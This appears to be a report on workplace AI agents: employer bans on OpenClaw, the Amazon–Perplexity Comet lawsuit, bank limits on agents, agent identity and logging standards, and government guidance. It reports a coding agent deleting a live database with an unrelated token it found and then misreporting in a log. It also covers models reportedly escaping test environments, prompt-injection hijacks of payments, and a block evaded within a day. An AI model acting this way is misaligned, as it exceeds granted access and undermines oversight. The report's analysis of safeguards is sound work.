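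Employers need to know how many people use agents without approval, but surveys of unapproved AI at work can easily mislead them. A survey that asks about "AI tools" counts chatbot and agent users together, so a high figure may mostly reflect chatbot use. The distinction matters because pasting a contract into an unapproved chatbot discloses that contract once, while connecting OpenClaw to a work mailbox gives it continuing access to everything there, along with the ability to send and delete messages.

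To tell whether a ban worked, an employer would need to count the agents in use before and after, including those on home computers, which it usually can't inspect. Asking staff to report their own installations, as some of the Chinese notices did, gives a lower bound. A strict ban can make that count less accurate, because people who fear punishment have a reason not to report.

A ban can help even if some staff ignore it. If most wait while OpenClaw's developers fix the worst flaws, fewer agents will hold company passwords in the meantime. grith accepts that a ban is right in the short term but argues that it doesn't remove the demand, because developers want agents and agents need access to the system. The firm profits if companies agree, but the queue in Shenzhen also suggests that the demand was real.

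### What each response requires

Employers that ban OpenClaw, test it in isolation or provide an approved version need different things to make their decision hold.

| Response | What the employer needs to enforce it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Control of company devices, and a way to keep unknown programs and computers out of company accounts | Staff use the agent at home or through a browser that is already signed in |
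| Isolated trial | A spare machine, accounts created for the agent, data the company can afford to lose, and limits on outgoing traffic | Someone connects a real account, or the trial is too small to expose faults |
| Approved alternative | An identity for each agent, limits set in code, logs, and staff to maintain them | The approved agent overreaches, or staff prefer the unrestricted one |

Running OpenClaw on an isolated machine does not protect data in online accounts that the agent can access. Yue's messages were in an email account, so a spare computer would not have saved them. Artificial data avoids this risk but makes the trial less informative, as the test inbox showed. A company could copy a large real mailbox into a test account, which would reproduce the volume without risking the originals. The copy would still contain confidential messages, so the limits on outgoing traffic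 would matter even more.

Providing an approved alternative requires the most from an employer. On 29 September 2026, the OpenClaw project announced OpenClaw Enterprise, a free platform for running such agents inside an organisation. Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that the platform combines sandboxes, detailed permissions, review by a model, and hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work. It began at OpenAI, which had hired Steinberger, and the OpenClaw Foundation now develops it with Red Hat and Nvidia.

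Lin names only Red Hat and OpenAI as testing the platform internally. Both also helped build it, so their use shows confidence in their own work more than independent approval. At OpenAI, one agent traces faults in the company's software, writes fixes and merges them. The platform had not yet reached version 1.0, and Lin considered it suitable for internal pilots. Red Hat presented a sandbox for OpenClaw agents in October (Hof, 2026, *Red Hat introduces sandbox for OpenClaw agents*).

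An employer that provides an approved agent still needs a ban to keep unapproved copies out. But staff have less reason to break the ban if the approved agent can do the work they wanted OpenClaw for. If its limits are too tight for that work, some will go back to their own copies.

### Which bans still stand

Massive is building products for OpenClaw, and its chief executive has said that the agent "might be a glimpse into the future", according to grith, but this doesn't show whether its staff are allowed to run OpenClaw on their laptops. Valere's 60 days ended long ago, but it is unclear whether the team's work led the company to lift its ban. The current positions of Meta, Naver, Kakao, Danggeun and the Chinese organisations that received the March notices are also unclear.

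Lin wrote in September that the default in most organisations was still to ban platforms like OpenClaw altogether. Lin based this on feedback from organisations but gave no count, and the post announced a product meant to overcome their objections. In November, Perry (2026) still described the agent in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* as very useful but a major security challenge.

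## Amazon and US banks: who may let an agent into an account or a system

An employer that bans OpenClaw owns the accounts it is trying to protect, but a shop or bank has less control because its customers hold the accounts and may have asked an agent to use them. The shop or bank still claims a say in whether agents get access, because it owns the computers the accounts run on. Amazon took this disagreement to court in November 2025 by suing Perplexity, the AI company that makes the agent browser Comet. By October 2026, several large US banks were trying to keep their customers' agents out of accounts.

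### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and has an optional agent called the Assistant, according to McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*. They wrote the brief for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), Mozilla and three other organisations that supported Perplexity.

Suppose a customer signed in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy a phone charger. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which choose the next step, such as clicking on a product. The Assistant then clicks, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon. The customer's password stays on the customer's computer. To identify the customer, the browser sends Amazon a cookie, a string of characters that Amazon gave it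 at sign-in, and the cookie is the same whether the customer or the Assistant clicks.

Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in Comet's user-agent string, a label that browsers send with their requests. Amazon would have used the label to block the Assistant.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) gives Amazon's account of what happened before the lawsuit. In November 2024, a Perplexity service called "Buy with Pro" was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent shopping in the store while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to identify the agent, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got past the block.

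Kaba, a lawyer for Amazon, sent the letter on 31 October and gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply. Amazon then sued. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which Amazon accuses Perplexity of disguising an automated browser as a human user to enter private customer accounts.

### Whose permission counts

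Amazon based its claims on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon had to prove under the CFAA that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon counted the cost of tracing and blocking Comet among its losses.

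Amazon argued that authorisation has to come from the owner of the computer being accessed, so customers may use their own accounts but can't let in a company that Amazon has turned away. Kaba's letter also gives practical reasons for refusing. Comet's agent may miss the best price, and it doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Researchers had also shown that attackers could hijack the agent, and Amazon can't manage that risk if it can't tell which visitors are agents.

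Perplexity replied that none of its computers had ever entered Amazon's, and that if anyone intended to reach a protected page such as the checkout, it was the customer who had asked for the purchase. McSherry and colleagues added that most Amazon pages are public and that Amazon's server sends them to any browser that requests them. They warned that Amazon's reading would give companies a veto over the tools people use on the web, which they would use against competitors.

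The point about public pages doesn't help much with the checkout, which requires an account. Perplexity's argument about the customer is stronger. Amazon lets customers buy chargers, and a customer who accepts a worse price to save time mainly harms themselves. This reasoning works less well against Amazon's security argument, because Amazon may have to sort out the orders that a hijacked agent places.

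Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco considered it a close question but sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even though its customers had, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). She issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues, barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems. Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained through that access and certify that it had complied, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

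The order never took full effect. Chesney gave Perplexity seven days to ask for a longer pause. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, granted one on 17 March (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

### How far Facebook v. Power Ventures fits

Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts together, and users gave it their Facebook logins. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it, but Power carried on. The court held that Facebook could revoke Power's access even though users had shared their logins voluntarily, and that Power broke the CFAA by continuing after the letter, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises.

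The judges in that case compared Facebook to a bank with safe deposit boxes. Someone who borrows a friend's key has the friend's permission to open the box but still needs the bank's permission to enter the building. If the bank has thrown the visitor out, having the key doesn't give them a right to come back.

Comet looks similar in that its users had agreed to the access, Amazon had objected and set up a block, and Perplexity had got around it. Kaba's letter quotes the 2016 court's warning that "technological gamesmanship" doesn't excuse a company whose permission has ended. At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that a user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

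On 4 August, Tung and two other judges ruled for Perplexity and cancelled the injunction. They reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". As a company, Perplexity counts as a person under the law, but its servers exchanged messages with the Assistant and never contacted Amazon's. So it was the customer who accessed Amazon, using the Assistant. Since Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon, the judges didn't need to decide whether it had authorisation. They rejected the California claim for the same reason.

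The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. If Perplexity's conduct broke it, customers who used Comet might have committed a crime by helping.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) sets out how the judges distinguished the two earlier cases that came closest:

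| Case | What the software did | Whose access was it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* (2016) | Caused messages to be sent on Facebook, using logins that users had shared | Power's; the court assumed this and concentrated on authorisation |
| *BrandTotal* (2022) | Collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer | The user's; the browser extension didn't contact Facebook's servers |
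| *Perplexity* (2026) | Clicked and navigated in the user's browser, on instructions from Perplexity's servers | The user's; only the browser contacted Amazon |

The distinction is a sound reading of the word "access", but it makes much depend on where the browser runs. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own server, the customer's request and the resulting order could be identical, but a Perplexity computer would be contacting Amazon. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies with agents to avoid such direct connections. ChatGPT's agent mode, which Michael and Roesner tested, uses a remote browser, so the ruling may not protect it. Perplexity's old "Buy with Pro" service would also be harder to defend, because it ordered through Perplexity's own accounts.

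MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association told the court that, in their ruling, the judges had overlooked facts showing Perplexity's control over the Assistant. In the charger example, the customer chooses the goal, but Perplexity's servers choose each click and possibly the charger too. It is a stretch to attribute all of these choices to the customer, although a customer who delegates a purchase has accepted that someone or something else will make them.

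The ruling also didn't establish that a user's permission is enough. *Power Ventures* still stands, so a company that does access a site's computers after the site has refused permission can't rely on its users' consent. The judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" and to the facts before them, and wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

### From hacking law to contract law

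Amazon also offered only weak evidence that it would suffer serious harm without an injunction. The judges thought that customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame it for a poor shopping experience, and they found the evidence of security risks limited. They concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against agents that go wrong and should be able to set the terms for agents' entry, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

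Amazon returned to the district court with an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. Since the appeal depended on what those servers did, the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it. Perplexity had defeated the injunction, but the case was still open in early December 2026, and the amended complaint was the latest reported step.

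The appeals court had left room for this change of approach, saying in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. In an earlier case, the company hiQ won a 2022 Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. But the district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ eventually accepted a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages.

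However, Amazon's terms bind its customers, so a lawsuit based on them may raise the question of what the customers did wrong. Eric Goldman, a law professor, makes this point in comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). If the user is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon might have claims against the user. Goldman worries that people could break the law by accident if every site owner set different rules for visiting. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a site owner who has stated their wishes clearly, and he doesn't expect an easy answer.

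Amazon can also block agents without going to court if it can recognise them. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison is weaker when the agent works inside an account the business has already given the customer.

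### US banks and their customers' agents

A bank has more at stake than a shop because an agent in a bank account can move the customer's savings. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, citing Axios, reports that in October 2026 Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the banks blocking customers' agents and changing their terms of service. Banks had detected agents in customer accounts, and some of the agents had tried to make transactions. Agents had also phoned banks.

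Bank policies often require customers to keep control of their accounts and not share them, so a customer who gives an agent a password may already be breaking the rules. Bank executives feared that an agent might spend or move money without the customer's explicit instructions. They also had trouble telling agents from people. An agent that works in the customer's own browser, as Comet's does, may look like the customer. A bank that can't recognise an agent can't reliably block it or enforce the new terms, which prohibit customers from using agents.

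A rule against sharing passwords doesn't cover every agent. A Comet user, for example, never gives Perplexity the password. A bank that wants to exclude such agents needs terms that also prohibit customers from acting through an agent.

Federal bank supervisors addressed parts of this problem before these agents appeared. In 2021 they issued joint guidance through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, titled *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*. It discusses the risks of customers letting outside firms, such as budgeting apps, into their accounts, but it doesn't settle whether a bank may refuse a customer's AI agent.

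The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more favourable to customers. It gives consumers a right to electronic information about their own accounts, and its definition of a consumer includes an agent or representative acting on their behalf. In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked for public comments on who can be such a representative. The lawmakers had people and firms in mind, so it is uncertain how the definition applies to software. The right covers only information, so it would help an agent that checks balances more than one that sends payments.

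### The banks' own agents

Banks also run their own agents, and by November some were restricting these too. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) attributes this to incidents in which experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and got into systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face (a model-sharing platform) and other organisations. Several banks then set up internal teams to examine their systems.

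According to the report, which relies on unnamed sources, banks were separating agents from critical systems and improving their ability to detect and stop harmful activity. One source said banks were limiting how long an agent can keep working, putting passwords and records out of its reach, and preparing to keep operations running if they have to shut an agent down. Two sources described test environments cut off from day-to-day banking systems and tighter limits on the credentials agents receive. Banks were also bringing agents into their existing identity and access systems.

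Most of these measures apply least privilege, and they are possible because the bank issues the agent's credentials. The bank can't apply them to a customer's agent that logs in with the customer's own credentials. Blocking such agents is crude, but a bank that offers no narrower kind of access has few other options.

The sources don't indicate how many banks took each measure or whether any bank's own agent had caused harm. One source said the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models.

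### A payment the customer didn't want

Suppose a customer gives an agent the password to a personal bank account and asks it to pay a $200 electricity bill, but the agent sends $2,000 to a stranger. The customer authorised the agent to sign in and pay the bill. The bank authorised the customer to use the account, and its terms prohibit sharing the password. Nobody authorised the $2,000 payment, but the bank received the instruction from a session opened with the correct password.

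In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from "unauthorized" electronic transfers, which are those that someone else starts without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. A customer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500, and customers can lose more if they fail to report a transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it.

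However, if the customer gave someone the card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. Under the official commentary on the rule, the customer is fully liable if, for example, a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given. If the company that runs the agent counts as such a person, the customer loses the whole $2,000.

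Arguing that the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held of Comet's Assistant, may not help the customer either. If the customer made the payment with a tool, nobody else started the transfer, and it falls outside Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer. The reasoning that protected customers' choice of agent in the Amazon case could therefore leave them to bear the loss from such a payment. However, the Ninth Circuit interpreted a different law, and a court could treat the agent differently under Regulation E.

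The result is more open to dispute if a prompt injection caused the payment. Suppose the electricity bill came in a fake email with hidden text telling the agent to pay the stranger. A lawyer for the customer could argue that the stranger started the transfer by taking control of the agent, and that the customer never gave the stranger any means of access. The commentary partly supports this argument, because it treats a transfer as unauthorised when the person making it obtained the customer's code by fraud. The bank's lawyer could answer that the stranger never had the code and only deceived an agent that the customer had let in. On that view, the case resembles a scammer persuading a customer to send money, which Regulation E generally doesn't cover.

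The banks' new terms may not settle who bears a loss, because federal law doesn't let a bank use its terms to take away the customer's protection. Under the commentary, carelessness alone doesn't increase what a customer owes for an unauthorised transfer. The bank's better argument is the exception for people to whom the customer gave access, which applies whatever the bank's terms say. It is less clear whether that exception covers an agent like Comet's, since the company behind the agent never receives the password.

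The customer could also try to recover the money from the agent's maker. The Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other kinds of lawsuit. But the maker's terms may prevent this. Kaba claims in the letter that Perplexity's terms disclaim responsibility for data security.

A customer who discovers the payment should immediately tell the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers, and change the password. This may not bring back the $2,000, but if the agent's company counts as someone the customer gave access to, the exception stops applying to transfers it makes after the notice.

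## Agent identities, delegated credentials and activity logs

Unlike the bank customer in that example, who chose to hand over a password, PocketOS never meant to give its coding agent the credential that the agent used to delete the company's live database. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

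PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Cursor, an agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to a service to show that it has access. It found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command, which deleted the live database in nine seconds.

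The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data.

### What the token allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, but it also allowed every other operation in the account, including deleting volumes. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of this and that its tokens can't be limited at all. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway disputes the second point. Abdelwahab writes that customers could choose a token for the whole account, for one workspace or for one project, down to a single environment, and that outside apps could request specific permissions through OAuth.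 Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which token to pick.

Both may be partly right. As Abdelwahab describes them, the three ordinary tokens differ in where they work but not in what they permit. A token confined to staging would have protected the live database. But if Crane needed to change the live site's addresses, even the narrowest token covering that site might have let the agent delete the site's data. Under least privilege, the token would have been able only to change web addresses.

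A delay would have made the mistaken PocketOS deletion easy to reverse. Customers could undo deletions made through Railway's website for 48 hours, but deletions sent by a program took effect immediately. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), staff had explained this difference to another customer, whose volume disappeared on 13 April. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions sent by programs.

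The agent's prompt also included instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the token worked whether or not the agent followed those instructions. Railway's server accepted the command, as it would have from any script, because the token identified an account and not the program using it.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan and colleagues, assesses three ways to let other people know what agents are doing. An agent identifier indicates whether an agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Real-time monitoring checks the agent's behaviour as it happens, and an activity log records it for later. Versions of these measures that collect more data reveal more about the agent but also tend to intrude more on its user.

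An identifier might have let Railway apply a stricter rule to agents, such as a delay on any deletion they request. Nine seconds was too short for a person monitoring the agent to step in, so software would have had to check the command before it ran. A log would have helped only after the deletion.

An identifier works only if the agent presents it, and Comet's agent didn't present one to Amazon. The PocketOS agent hid nothing, but it used a token made for ordinary scripts, which had no place for an agent's name. An identifier is dependable only when the service requires it as part of the credential.

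### Who issues which token

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, explains why OAuth is a poor fit for agents. OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that one program then contacts one service. An agent may act hours after its user has left and call several services in a row. Organisations that use OAuth unchanged therefore tend to either let the agent reuse the person's own token, so it appears to be that person, or give it a key with broad access that never changes.

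*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, proposes three tokens that build on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons.

| Token | Who issues or signs it | What a service can check |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The OpenID provider, where the user signs in | Which user is behind the request |
| Agent-ID token | The agent's owner, who controls its secret keys | Which agent is calling, and what its owner states about its abilities and limits |
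| Delegation token | The user | That this user authorised this agent, and for what |

The delegation token contains a reference to each of the other two tokens, such as a hash, which is a short code that is computed from a text and changes if the text does. If a thief copied the delegation token and attached it to a different agent's ID, the reference wouldn't match.

Suppose Crane had used this design to let an agent add a web address. Crane signs in, and the provider issues Crane a user ID token. The agent has its own ID token from its owner. Crane then signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens and allows changes to web addresses. When the agent contacts Railway, Railway checks the signatures, checks that the references match, and compares the requested action with what Crane allowed. Railway accepts the new address but would refuse to delete a volume, even if the agent requested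 it.

But the design wouldn't have helped PocketOS if the old token had stayed in its file and Railway had still accepted it, because the agent could have used that token instead of its limited credential. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told the US government that people and agents expect more fine-grained results from identity and access systems than organisations have so far implemented. Crane could also have signed a delegation that was too broad because that was the easiest choice, which is why the original token was too broad. And a signature shows who made a statement about an agent but doesn't show that the statement is true.

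The design becomes more complicated when an agent passes part of a job to a second agent, because the service must then verify that the user authorised the first agent and that the first agent passed on no more permissions than it had. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token that carries this chain of authorisation in a form services can verify. One alternative it describes is to keep the real credentials in a vault and give the agent only a reference to them, so that a search of the disk would not reveal any usable credentials.

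### NIST's project

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) outlined a possible project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) and asked for comments by 2 April. The project would apply existing standards to five tasks: telling agents from people, limiting what agents may do, linking each agent to the person it acts for, logging its actions, and tracking where its instructions and data came from.

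Booth and colleagues mostly pose questions. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They also ask about agents that combine data from several sources, because the combination may be something the user isn't allowed to see, even if each source is harmless alone. A third question is how to make agents log their actions and intent in a record nobody can tamper with.

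The first phase covers agents that organisations run themselves and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. It therefore won't settle how a bank should treat a customer's agent, though later phases might. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of a talk by Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on those responses to describe what organisations were doing wrong. Three of its warnings closely match the PocketOS case: agents carry long-lived tokens, people leave these tokens unprotected in configuration files, and agents with a goal may look for forgotten credentials that give them more access. NIST recommends using short-lived tokens that work for one narrow purpose at one service, and tying each token to a secret key so that a thief who steals the token alone can't use it. The key gives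 less protection against an agent running under its user's own account, because the agent may be able to reach the key as well.

NIST admits that consumers are harder to help than companies. Organisations are still in the early stages of developing ways to bind an agent's credential to its user, and people will keep giving agents their passwords until the secure method is also easy.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series that began with *Back to the Future*, followed on 27 October, and Galluzzo was due to present the next steps on 10 November. The main output is to be a practice guide with example systems built in NIST's laboratories from products on the market. In August, NIST said its formal publications were still planned.

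### A specimen log entry

Suppose Maria Ortiz, a developer at an imaginary rental company, asks a coding agent to repair the test version of the company's website. The agent deletes a volume along the way. A useful log entry might look like this:

| Field | Specimen entry | Question an auditor could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Maria Ortiz, signed in through the company's identity service | Whose authority did the agent use? |
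| Agent | Coding agent, running copy 789 | Did a person or an agent do this, and which agent? |
| Model version | Model name, release 2026-11 | Did other agents on this version make the same mistake? |
| Authority | Token D-31: restart services and delete volumes in the test environment, until 18:00 | Did the agent have permission at that moment? |
| Action | 1 December, 14:32:07: delete volume "bookings-test" | What did the agent do, and when? |
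| Result | Deleted; recoverable until 3 December, 14:32 | Did it work, and can anyone still undo it? |
| Approval | Maria Ortiz clicked "Allow" at 14:32:05, two seconds after the request appeared | Who approved it? |

Several of these fields could come from the agent's token. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, includes a sample token for an email assistant. The token lists the model, its version and provider, the running copy of the assistant, the person who delegated the work and the purpose. It allows the assistant to read and draft emails and view the calendar, and it expires after 24 hours.

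The same table filled in for PocketOS would have shown no violation, because the authority field would have read "full access to the account", which includes deleting a volume. An auditor could detect the overreach only by comparing the action with what Crane's company had asked the agent to do, so the log also needs to include the original request or at least a stated purpose.

### Why the agent shouldn't write its own record

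After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent answered that it had guessed the command would affect only staging, had checked nothing and had broken every principle it had been given. Crane calls this a written confession and treats it as evidence. But the model was replying to an accusing question after the event, and a plausible explanation would have read much the same whether or not it was correct. The command that Railway received is better evidence because it shows the volume's identifier and the kind of token without relying on the agent's explanation.

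*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that software agents have an advantage over human ones because developers can make them automatically record everything they do. That advantage is lost if the model writes the record, because it may report a failed action as a success, as with the food order whose log listed three items while the cart held two. A prompt injection could also make it leave something out. In the specimen, the identity service should therefore supply the person's identity, the hosting company should supply the action and its result, and the permission software should supply the approval.

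A log also needs protection from later changes. One common method puts a hash of each entry into the next one, so altering an old entry breaks every link after it. Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain, which is a reason to keep a copy where neither the agent nor its user can write. These measures don't detect entries that were false when the software first stored them.

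### What a recorded approval shows

The last row of the specimen shows that someone using Ortiz's account clicked "Allow", but not that Ortiz read the request. The two-second response suggests Ortiz didn't. Security specialists want records that prevent people from denying what they did, a property called non-repudiation. NIST warns that approvals lose this value when people click by reflex. It compares this to an attack in which thieves with a stolen password send sign-in requests to the owner's phone until the owner tires of them and accepts one.

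The experiments on permission requests suggest that such a record would often mislead. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and a log would have listed each approval as an informed decision by a professional. The testers also saw a different command from the one that ran, so a log that stored only the command that ran would have misrepresented what they had agreed to. A log should keep the exact text the person saw. Even someone who read that text carefully may have lacked the facts needed to refuse, like the user who approved sending report.csv without knowing what was in it.

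The time people take to answer is a useful warning sign across many requests, but weak evidence about any single one. A developer who knows a command well can judge it in two seconds, and someone who leaves the request open during a phone call may never read it.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders have little public information for judging whether to trust an agent with a credential. The 2025 AI Agent Index found that developers publish far more about what their agents can do than about safety. Of the 30 agents it covered, 25 had no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and 23 had none from outside testers. At least six used browser labels and network addresses that made them look like people to the websites they visited. Some developers may have run tests or kept logs that they didn't publish. A company choosing an agent can ask for these privately, but a shop or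 bank whose website the agent visits usually can't.

### Privacy, employers and small developers

Identifying agents could expose the people who use them, because several services that saw the same identifier could combine what each had learned about a person. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares visiting several airline websites with telling an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price limit and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. The instructions to the agent reveal much more about the person than the website visits do.

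Flanagan argues that a service often doesn't need to know who the user is. It can recognise software as an agent without identifying the person behind it, and it can check that the agent has authority for an action without learning who granted it. But she worries that the information that services exchange in order to trust an agent will identify its user anyway. For example, the sample token in *OpenID Connect for Agents* names both the person who delegated the work and the purpose of the work. OpenID Connect already lets a provider give each service a different identifier for the same user, which makes it harder to match that user across services, but this doesn't help if the purpose field identifies the person.

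Researchers who want to learn from logs face the same problem. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that some researchers have protected privacy by giving agents test tasks instead of reading real users' records. It predicts that technical methods will allow monitoring of real agents too. But a test task would have revealed the danger at PocketOS only if it had included a forgotten token.

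Employers want to know which employee an agent acted for, so hiding the user's identity would not work for them. But the log also records what Ortiz asked for, when she was working and how quickly she answered, and a manager could use it to measure her performance. Booth and colleagues ask how to tie agents' actions to people but not how to limit what employers learn about their staff by doing so. An employer could store the requests separately from the actions and open them only after an incident, though employees would have to trust it to do so.

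Managing identities and reviewing logs is hardest for small companies, which may have nobody to do it. NIST's response is to build on existing standards and commercial products. The PocketOS case suggests that platforms could also take on the work. Railway now delays volume deletions by 48 hours, which protects every customer who deletes a volume, including those who don't know what kind of token they hold.

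Small developers of agents could also be shut out. If shops and banks accept only agents they recognise, a new developer needs their approval, which they may have commercial reasons to withhold. Flanagan mentions that an agent which compares prices and completes a purchase never shows its user an advertisement. Chan and colleagues accept that their measures could concentrate power, and consider agents that people run themselves as well as those that large companies host. In the design by South and colleagues, the agent's owner controls its keys, so a small developer can create an identity for an agent without a larger company's permission, although a shop can still reject the agent after verifying that identity.

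## Government rules and guidance: Singapore's framework compared with others

Railway could change how its servers handle deletions, but it can't decide how its customers supervise their agents. Governments can regulate that supervision, and in 2026 several published rules or advice. Singapore's voluntary advice covers the whole process of running an agent at work. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and will cover few of the agents that do ordinary office work.

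Singapore's government announced the first version of its framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) followed in May and was updated in June. It draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

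Suppose a furniture wholesaler receives 600 supplier invoices a month. It wants an agent to read each invoice, match it with the order and the delivery note, and pay it.

### Bounding the risk beforehand

IMDA asks organisations to estimate how much harm an agent's mistake could do and how likely a mistake is. The harm depends on what data the agent can see, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Mistakes are more likely if the agent plans its own steps, the task is complicated or the agent reads text from outside sources. The invoice agent has several of these risk factors, since it moves money and reads documents written by strangers.

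IMDA sets no level of risk at which a company should decide against using an AI agent, so the wholesaler has to decide whether the risk left after all precautions is tolerable. IMDA points out that ordinary software with fixed steps suits some jobs better. Comparing the amount on an invoice with the amount on an order may be one of them.

If the wholesaler goes ahead, it should give the agent only the access the job needs and have a way to take it offline. The agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department. It should not have any permission that the person authorising it lacks. IMDA prefers deterministic limits over instructions in a prompt.

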